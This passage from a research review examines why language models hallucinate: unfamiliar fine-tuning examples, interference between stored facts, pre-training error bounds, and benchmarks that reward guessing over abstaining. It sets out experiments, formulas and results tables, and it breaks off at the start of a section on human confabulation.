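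Two other studies of distillation offer some support for this view. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that self-distillation can suppress the doubts a model expresses while solving mathematics problems. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) attributes factual errors in student models to overconfidence inherited from their teachers. However, its examples are questions the students had answered correctly before distillation, so they show knowledge loss and provide little evidence about guessing at unknown facts.

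### A best guess for unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the general idea into a prediction about which answers a model will give. When a training question is familiar, the base model already links it to the right answer, and SFT can build on that link. When it is unfamiliar, there is no link to build on. The model can still lower its total loss on such questions by finding one response, or one set of probabilities, that does reasonably well on all of them. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and define it as

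$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target for example $i$, and $L$ is the loss. The distribution $P$ does not depend on the question. For SFT, the best choice is simply the frequency of each target among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would learn this distribution in training and fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

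They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A, B, C and D. In one run, the four letters were equally common among the targets. In the other, they were equally common for familiar questions, but the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On those unfamiliar questions, a model that cannot distinguish which of the two is right minimizes its loss by giving each a probability of ½. Its average loss is then 0.69, compared with 1.39 if it spread its probability evenly over all four letters.

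On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct answer. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C. This indicates that the second model had learned a separate response for unfamiliar questions. If it had learned only the overall frequency of the letters, its predictions would have approached 37.5% each for B and C, which was their share of all targets because familiar and unfamiliar questions each made up half of the training set. Damage to stored facts might have left the model unsure of the answer, but would not explain why it favoured B and C.

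Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on TriviaQA in three ways. The second and third training sets contained the same number of "I don't know" targets.

| Targets in training | Responses as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| The correct answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
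| "I don't know" to a random selection of questions, the correct answer to the rest | A mixture of answers and "I don't know" that did not depend on familiarity |

The third run provides the control that Wee and Baghdadi's experiment lacked. It had as many refusals as the second run and differed only in which questions received them, yet the model did not learn to refuse the questions it couldn't answer. A demonstrator's honest "I don't know" may also help little, because it reflects what the demonstrator doesn't know, which the model may know.

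The second run is more encouraging because SFT alone taught the model when to abstain, after the researchers had questioned the base model and matched the training targets to what it knew. Schulman had thought SFT could teach a model to express uncertainty but not when to do so, and Goldberg had concluded that developers had to use reinforcement learning. The method could work only because the model has some internal sign of whether a question is familiar. Schulman also believed that models have such a sign, at least for simple questions.

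The experiments have some limits. Kang and colleagues counted a trivia question as unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than six of 12 attempts, so the model could sometimes answer some of the unfamiliar questions. They used LoRA throughout and did not test full fine-tuning. They did get similar results on TriviaQA with a second model, Mistral 7B, and saw the same fallback after reinforcement learning.

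A larger gap is that every training set included the unfamiliar questions. The runs show that the targets for such questions determine what a model says when it lacks an answer, but not whether training on true answers to them makes it guess more than leaving the questions out would. Becker and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Stick to What You Know* by varying the share of known claims in the training data. A base model that has seen a few solved examples also guesses, as PaLM did about Benedict.

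The idea that a model makes a single guess for all unfamiliar questions also cannot be literally true outside multiple-choice tests, because such a model would sometimes answer a "who" question with a date. A real model presumably uses information in the question, such as the kind of answer required, and guesses within those limits. That is closer to Gao's account, in which the model draws $h$ from its expectations about the particular case.

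An example of longer answers from Kang and colleagues fits this reading. One training set describes little-known people in detail, such as Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian on record to be killed by a car in Great Britain. When asked about Edith Wilson, a model trained on this set correctly called her a former First Lady of the United States, but wrongly said that she was married to Lyndon Johnson and had once been a seamstress. A model trained on a set that left out the unfamiliar details said only that she was a former First Lady. Both answers suited the question, and each model had learned from its training how much detail to give.

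## The view that new facts damage the memory of old ones

Kaplan and colleagues attribute knowledge loss to damage to stored facts rather than a learned habit of guessing. On their account, a model starts naming Donizetti as the composer of *Norma* because training wrote new facts into the same weights that stored the old one. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a neural network can lose what it learned earlier when it trains on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If this explains the loss in SFT, unknown facts do harm only when the model stores them, and developers might be able to keep such facts in the training data and protect the old ones by other means.

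### Invented places

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the damage, more than one of which could be true. The first is Schulman's behavioural explanation, that SFT teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. They took this to predict similar damage from any set of unknown facts, whatever their subject. The second is limited capacity, in which new facts push out old ones for lack of room. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of all kinds. The third is interference, in which storing one memory damages another that resembles it. The damage should then fall mainly on old facts about things similar to those in the new facts.

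To separate them, the researchers invented places, assigned each a real country at random, and trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B to give the country for each place. They made some of the names by recombining tokens from real place names, so that Bergamo and Pasadena produced "Bergadena". The other places had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000 new facts, and the model learned all of them in every run. The researchers then measured how far its accuracy on real places outside the training set had fallen from its peak.

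Accuracy fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every size. Replacing the countries with invented country names or random labels made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with identifiers.

So a lack of capacity did not cause the model to lose old facts. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether capacity could ever run out, because picking one of about 200 countries takes fewer than eight bits, and a million such choices use little of the capacity of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

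In a second test, the researchers varied the resemblance by degrees, replacing one or two tokens of each recombined name with pieces of random identifiers. They trained on 10,000 facts of each type. They measured resemblance as the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented places and of real cities, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

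| Names in the training set | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Recombined names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Recombined names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The similarities come from the base model, so fine-tuning did not create them.

These results rule out a habit of answering that spreads equally to all questions, but not a more selective one. Kang and colleagues had shown that a model can learn one response for familiar questions and another for unfamiliar ones. A model trained on identifiers might similarly learn to name a country whenever it sees an odd-looking string, which would not affect its answers about Milan. The more the invented names looked like real ones, the more often this habit would carry over to real places, and accuracy would fall in the same order.

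The wrong answers would be more informative than the accuracy figures. If new facts distort the memory of old ones, wrong answers about Milan should name the countries assigned to the invented names closest to it more often than other countries. Guessing should not produce this pattern.

The 39-point loss on real places is easier to explain as damage from interference than as a habit of guessing when unsure. All the real places in the test were HighlyKnown, and a habit of guessing should affect such facts last.

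### How a new fact can leak onto an old one

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of storage in which a cue retrieves an answer. When the language model reads "Milan", it computes a vector $k_{\text{Milan}}$, which serves as the cue, or key. Each possible answer $y$ also has a vector, $u_y$. The memory is a matrix that adds up one key-answer pair for every stored fact:

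$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top}$$

where $f(x)$ is the answer stored for subject $x$. One term in the sum pairs Milan with Italy. To answer a question about $x$, the model gives every candidate answer a score and outputs the highest:

$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

Milan's key matches its own term best, so Italy gets the highest score. Other stored places also contribute to the scores, to the extent that their keys overlap with Milan's.

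Training on the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\, k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The change shrinks to nothing as the model becomes certain of Greece.

The same matrix also answers questions about Milan, so Milan's scores change too:

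$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which measures overlap. The part before the dot depends only on the answers and is the same for every old fact. The part after it, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of the change carries over to Milan's scores. If the keys were at right angles, Milan's scores would not change. Because the keys overlap, Greece's score rises relative to Italy's, and the model forgets the old fact if Greece's score passes Italy's.

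One new fact will rarely be enough, but the effects of many accumulate. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of losing an old fact $x$ as

$$\Pr[\text{forget } x] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_x}{\eta\sqrt{S_x/d}}\right)$$

Here $m_x$ is the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and $g$ is a decreasing function. $S_x$ is the sum of the squared overlaps between $x$ and all the new subjects. The model is therefore more likely to lose an old fact when there are more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely to lose it when the correct answer started with a larger lead.

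Research on knowledge editing, which changes single facts directly in a model's weights, supports the central step. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives a similar interference term, which vanishes only when a weighted overlap between the edited key and the stored key is zero. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that in GPT-J, an older open model, two edits about the same subject had almost identical keys, and the second often undid the first. Edits about different subjects interfered much less.

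The derivation simplifies by assuming that every new fact has a different answer, although the invented places shared a limited set of countries. It also treats the keys as fixed during training, but the researchers' measurements show that they moved. The representations of real places drifted by about 5% in the first epoch, whatever the model was learning. The drift stayed at that level when the model learned identifiers but grew to about 11% when it learned name-like places. Some of the damage may therefore occur because Milan's key has changed and no longer retrieves the answer stored for it.

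Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which condition does more harm. Its ranking is correct among training sets of the same size, but not always between sizes, at least with the similarities in the table. For a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, $S_x$ is at least 200,000. For ten thousand name-like places, it is at most 10,000, because no squared overlap exceeds 1. The formula therefore predicts more loss from the identifiers, but the loss was at most 4 points from the identifiers and 10.3 from the names. Perhaps all keys share a large common component, which raises their raw similarity without making the model confuse them.

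The evidence is also mixed for the prediction about firmly held facts. As predicted, the models Kaplan and colleagues tested lost more accuracy on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones, but PaLM lost more on HighlyKnown facts when it was trained only on unknown facts.

### Preventing the loss

Stronger evidence comes from changing how the model learns. Kaplan and colleagues reused their half-and-half mixture of real HighlyKnown and Unknown facts but froze some of the model's weights. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which earlier research had linked to storing facts.

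| Weights trained | Unknown training facts learned | Known training facts correct | Other known facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward output matrix only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward input matrices only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward weights | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, no unknown facts in training | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

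The attention-only model was trained on the same unknown answers as the others and learned the question format, but it stored almost none of the new facts and kept nearly all the old ones. Training on unknown answers is therefore not enough to cause knowledge loss. The loss grew with the number of new facts the model stored, whichever weights it used.

How to protect old facts in practice is less certain. According to the paper's appendix on larger models, training the whole attention part does not protect them, and developers must restrict training to a single attention matrix. This conflicts with the small model's results in the table.

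Freezing weights suits developers who want the model to learn a format or style. For those who want it to learn the new facts as well, Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation, in which a frozen earlier copy of the model acts as a teacher. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, saved a copy, and continued training on known and unknown facts together with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}$$

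$$L_{\text{distill}} = \tau^2\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{teacher}}/\tau)\;\|\;\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{student}}/\tau)\big)$$

averaged over the tokens in each batch. $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss, and $z$ stands for the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's. The researchers set the weight $\lambda$ to 1 and the temperature $\tau$, which controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top answers, to 0.5. In the on-policy self-distillation that Zhang and colleagues studied, the teacher had seen extra material. Here it has seen nothing the student lacks, and it serves only to hold the student near its earlier predictions.

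Self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts. In the two larger models, it left accuracy on known facts 2 to 3 points below the level reached by training without unknown facts, compared with 11 to 12 points below for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Several methods that restrict changes to the weights, including LoRA, left accuracy between 80% and 84% at their best settings, while self-distillation left it at 91%.

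Knowledge loss is therefore avoidable when a model learns new facts. The result is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a penalty on the outputs works because interference appears as changes in the scores of competing answers, which a general limit on weight changes does not target. But a new habit of guessing would also change the outputs, so the same penalty would limit it too.

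The researchers also tested both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. They had another language model judge whether the answers to 200 instructions were better than reference answers, and separately measured accuracy on facts the base model knew well.

| Training | Answers preferred to the reference | Known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
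| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The first column shows answer quality after four epochs and the second shows factual accuracy after five. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on known facts rose to 86.9% by the third epoch and then fell, so stopping earlier would also have avoided the loss. The differences are small for the size of the tests. Self-distillation answered 13 more of the 229 factual questions correctly than ordinary SFT did. The preference score varied by up to two points across repeated evaluations of the same base model, so the two methods were about equal in answer quality.

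### Whether the old facts survive

A fact that a model no longer produces may still be in its weights. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on one task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on another. To test whether the model had lost the knowledge, the researchers briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It recovered facts that were not in the retraining data, so its weights must still have contained them.

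Dang and colleagues looked for the cause in attention. As a model starts to answer a question about a person, it gives some weight to the tokens of the person's name. The more unknown facts they put into training, the less weight the model gave to the name, and the more errors it made about people it had already learned about. When they added a penalty that kept the attention outputs close to their values before training, the errors became much less frequent.

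Changing the order of the data also reversed much of the damage. When a model was trained on unknown facts first and known facts in the last fifth of the data, its accuracy on other known facts came close to that of a model trained on known facts alone. Shuffling the same examples worked less well. The known facts at the end also helped with kinds of fact they did not include, which suggests that they restored access to old facts rather than teaching them again.

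*How do language models learn facts?* suggests that the damage is in the feed-forward memory rather than in attention. In its experiments, a small transformer was trained from scratch on invented biographies. Its accuracy on old facts collapsed when it was trained on new ones, but its attention patterns hardly changed. A much simpler network with no attention, trained on 8,192 key-answer pairs, showed the same loss. Further training on people the transformer had seen only rarely did not cause the collapse, and accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

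The attention penalty doesn't settle the matter. An attention layer's output depends on the output of the feed-forward layers below it, so limiting the attention output also restricts those layers. On real questions from EntityQuestions, the penalty reduced errors even though attention to the name fell further, so weaker attention to names cannot be the whole cause of the errors.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026), a model learned 20 invented facts one after another. By the end, it could no longer answer any questions about some of the earlier facts. Yet the sentences stating those facts typically kept 69% of the probability they had gained when the model learned them.

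### Damage to other kinds of fact

In their experiments with invented places, Kaplan and colleagues asked only which country a place is in, so the results cannot explain why learning some kinds of fact made PaLM worse at others, such as who founded a company. A village and a company need not have similar names. A key may also reflect the wording of the question, and Dang and colleagues found that damage spreads more between questions with similar wording. However, training on the questions about random identifiers did almost no harm, even though they used the same wording as those about real cities.

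Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a broader account of overlap. They write each key as

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a component that all keys share, $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shared part. If the new answers all belong to one region of the vocabulary, the new facts push the shared component in the same direction. The representations of old facts then move together towards the new answers. Their positions relative to one another barely change, so the old facts are hidden but still there. A slower process alters individual facts and does lasting damage.

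The shift can also reverse. Transformers contain normalisation steps that keep the size of a representation fixed, so the part that identifies each fact shrinks as the shared part grows. This helps at first, while the identifying parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift gets in the way, and further training reverses it. The old facts then become available again, even though the model has not retrained on them.

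Palit and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 1B, an open model, by tracking its recall of a varied set of facts it already knew while they taught it new ones. In one run they taught it about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. In another they taught it which companies made certain real products. No new answer began with the same token as any of the old answers they tracked. Recall of old facts fell in both runs. In the first run it recovered as the model learned the new facts, then slowly declined, but in the second it never recovered. The researchers attribute the difference to hints in the product facts. The type of a product suggests the type of company that makes it, so the shared shift remains useful.

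They then removed the single strongest direction of change from each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both runs, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is direct evidence that, at least in this model, a shared change can hide facts unrelated to the new ones. Such a change might also explain PaLM's lasting losses, because real names in EntityQuestions often contain clues to the answers.

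So overlap can explain harm across relations, but only if it includes what all keys have in common. Kaplan and colleagues tested a different claim, that the damage falls on similar entities. Including what all keys share also brings the interference view closer to its rival, because a shared push towards new kinds of answer, whatever the question, is much like a learned tendency to respond in a certain way.

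The answers matter more in this account than they did in the Bergadena experiments. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), for example, a model that had learned a text containing the colour word "vermilion" produced that word in unrelated contexts, in place of answers it had previously given with confidence. Kaplan and colleagues may have seen little effect from the type of answer because they assigned countries at random and trained until the model knew every new fact, by which point a shared shift should have faded.

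The form of the training data also matters. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one invented fact and then ten others. The model then answered about 8% of questions on the first fact correctly when each later fact was taught as one repeated statement, and about 46% when each was taught through varied examples. The facts were the same in both cases, so the similarity of their subjects cannot explain the gap. Reducing the overlap between successive weight updates did not clearly help (46.7% against 44.4%), but the updates already overlapped very little. Facts learned in pre-training may be more robust than these newly taught ones.

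### Questions the model could never answer

Kaplan and colleagues measured only knowledge loss, so their case against the behavioural explanation does not apply to answering questions beyond a model's knowledge. Even their attention-only model, which got only 1% of the unknown training questions right, may have learned to guess at the rest.

Overlap between keys might explain errors about things the model never knew, which damage to old memories cannot explain. The key for an unfamiliar name will partly match the keys of stored names, so the memory returns some answer even when it holds none for that name.

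*How do language models learn facts?* offers some support for this view. Its small transformer learned the biographies of thousands of invented people (128,000 in some runs), each with six attributes, such as a university and an employer. Early in training, the model predicted answers according to their overall frequency, which is the best a model can do for someone it knows nothing about. As soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident errors about people it had never seen. These errors appeared during pre-training, before any fine-tuning. The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it knew. The paper suggests that storing more people could bring their keys closer together and make strangers harder to recognise, but does not test this.

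## The view that the main causes lie outside supervised fine-tuning

A language model can invent facts before any fine-tuning, as PaLM's base model did when it placed Benedict in four different states. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace such errors to pre-training and argue that they persist because of how developers grade finished models. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. If they are right, models would make such errors even if SFT taught them nothing harmful.

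### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model will produce false statements even if its training text contains none. Their proof treats the model as a classifier that counts a text as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and as an error otherwise. A model that cannot separate valid texts from errors in this way will also generate errors.

Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. Half of the classification test consists of valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution $p$. The other half consists of errors, all equally likely. The model $\hat{p}$ classes a text as valid if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the probability that it generates an error satisfies

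$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$$

where $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, here the gap between the total probability the model gives to these texts and how often they really occur.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. A false text that the classifier accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates that text with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. The model rarely generates the valid texts that the classifier rejects. If the model is calibrated, it gives the texts below the $1/|E|$ threshold about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. Valid texts can take up at most $|V|/|E|$ of this probability, so the rest goes to errors.

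Suppose someone asks for a birthday the model has never seen, and the training text always answers such questions with a date. The model's best option is to give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Since 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. The lower bound on the model's error rate is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

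A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because the training text never gives that response. Its $\delta$ is 1, so the bound does not rule out any error rate. The theorem therefore applies only to models that are roughly calibrated. Pre-training tends to produce such models, because if $\delta$ were large, the model could lower its loss just by scaling the probabilities of the texts above the threshold up or down. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning.

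### Facts seen only once

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a birthday. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$, the share of the $N$ training examples whose fact appears exactly once:

$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

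Here $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability. The bound builds on a method of Alan Turing's that uses the share of observations occurring only once to estimate how much of a distribution a sample has missed. If a fifth of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The third term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples but half a point for a billion, so the bound is informative mainly for very large collections.

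Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version, without prompts or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The later version holds however many "I don't know" answers the training text contains, so adding more would not remove the errors.

Models also make errors that missing facts do not explain. They have often invented titles of books and articles, even though real titles usually appear many times online. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would.

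Models can also fail to use facts they know. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" can be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models made many of these errors even though they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. Hu and colleagues attribute this to associations that are very common in pre-training text, such as the one between Einstein and relativity. However, they tested finished models and did not vary how often the associations appeared, so their results cannot separate the effects of pre-training from those of SFT.

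### When guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce these errors to zero. On this argument, it has not done so because most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable model that abstains.

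Suppose a correct answer earns $r$, a wrong answer costs $c$, and abstaining earns $a$. A model whose answer has probability $q$ of being right expects $qr - (1-q)c$ from giving it. Answering is better than abstaining when

$$q > \frac{a + c}{r + c}$$

If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, answering raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses one point and abstaining earns zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold rises to 75% if a wrong answer loses three points and to 90% if it loses nine.

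Kang and colleagues tested how such rewards affect a model. They trained Llama 2 7B with reinforcement learning under two schemes that both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining earned 0, guessing earned more on average only if the model had more than a 60% chance of being right. When abstaining earned −3, the same as a wrong answer, guessing never did worse than abstaining. A random guess on a question with four options earns an average of −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

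On both MMLU and TriviaQA, the models behaved as this calculation predicts. Both favoured the correct answer on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model that lost three points for abstaining guessed at random more often, while the other abstained more often. Rewards can therefore determine whether a model answers beyond its knowledge, as the targets did in Kang and colleagues' SFT experiments.

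### What the tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an honest "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

In February 2026 they ran four models then among the leaders on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores.

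| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on accuracy but second if each wrong answer loses a point. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but also its correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who judged only by accuracy would reject the safeguard.

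The rules of the test do not fully explain the guessing, though. When the researchers told the four models that they would lose three or nine points for a wrong answer, all of them still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, also acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence which models and training methods developers choose, and Kalai and colleagues did not measure how strong that influence is.

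Newer models differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures this as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026), a personal blog post from June, quotes rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that the 4.2% rate of Google's model was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. That figure comes from version 1.1 of the test, so it may not be comparable with the earlier ones. These differences show that a high rate of guessing is avoidable, but not which stage of training is responsible, since developers also use different SFT data.

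### What later training changes

Becker and colleagues tested three versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which its developers had released from successive stages of training. The first version came after SFT, the second after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and the third after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The researchers asked each version for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects, from a test called WildHalu.

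| Stage | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.7% | 9 | 77.9% | 7 |
| Preference optimisation | 45.7% | 200 | 76.6% | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.8% | 229 | 78.5% | 29 |

These figures imply that the number of unsupported claims in the biographies fell from about 10,500 to 4,500. Much of the drop came from refusals. The biographies the models did write averaged about 21 unsupported claims both before and after preference optimisation, and then about 17. The later stages improved results on WildHalu only slightly, and the model seldom refused there. This suggests the later stages mainly taught the model to decline questions about people it knew little about. The comparison does not include the base model, so it cannot show whether the earlier willingness to answer came from SFT or from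 pre-training.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning directly in *TruthRL*. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which its developer had already fine-tuned, and tested it on four sets of questions that it had to answer from memory. The table shows the average results in percent.

| Further training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
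| SFT on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for questions the model always failed | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 0 for abstaining (TruthRL) | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Both reinforcement-learning runs gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model produced several responses to each question, and training favoured those with rewards above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, and abstaining also earns −1, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. If abstaining earns 0, the abstentions earn more than the wrong answers, so training favours them. When the group also contains a correct answer, that answer earns the most, and the model learns to abstain less on such questions. The model can therefore learn when to abstain without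 anyone first sorting the questions by what it knows.

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half and lost only about one point of accuracy. In the run that penalised abstaining, abstention disappeared and wrong answers rose by ten points. That run is the more direct test of Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading, because it used the scoring rule as a training signal.

### How much supervised fine-tuning adds

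Errors in base models show that SFT is not necessary for hallucination, but SFT could still make it worse. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite Gekhman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on new information can eventually increase hallucination. Their theorem also isn't restricted to pre-training. Applied to SFT, which minimises the same kind of loss, it leads to much the same conclusion as Gao's argument about imitation.

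The TruthRL experiment provides evidence of such an effect. SFT on correct answers raised the share of wrong answers by 22 points, about 15 from fewer abstentions and seven from lower accuracy. The targets were bare answers, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the model stopped reasoning before it answered. The drop in abstentions is harder to explain that way, but it reflects how far SFT can undo a habit of abstaining that earlier fine-tuning had probably taught. A base model may abstain less to begin with, so the drop could be smaller.

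Becker and colleagues ran a controlled comparison starting from a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. When the factual claims in the training targets were all known to the model, 51.8% of the claims in its biographies were supported, compared with 39.1% when they were all unknown. These percentages imply that training on known rather than unknown claims reduced the number of unsupported claims by more than half in biographies, mostly through refusals, and by about a sixth on WildHalu. The comparison estimates the effect of unknown claims in one small model, and its contrast between all-known and all-unknown targets is more extreme than in ordinary data, where about a fifth of the claims were unknown.

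Knowledge loss appears to contribute much less. In Gekhman and colleagues' run on the natural mixture, training past the early-stopping point accounted for only about 3% of PaLM's final errors. Most of the other errors were on facts the base model could not reliably produce, and the model had no option to abstain.

In these experiments, supervised fine-tuning accounts for anywhere from a few percent of errors to more than half, depending on the target answers, the questions and whether the model can decline to answer. Its share in a finished model is unknown, because Becker and colleagues did not test whether the benefit of training on answers the model already knows lasts through later preference training and reinforcement learning.

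## How psychology explains source errors and clinical confabulation

Psychologists studied sincere, fluent falsehoods in people long before language models produced any, and they too have argued over whether the speaker is making up for missing knowledge. Healthy people often mistake where a memory came from, for instance by believing they saw something they only imagined. Some people with brain damage describe, with complete conviction, events that never happened to them. The oldest explanation is that these patients invent answers to fill gaps in their memory, but experiments have given it little support.

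### Inferring where a memory came from

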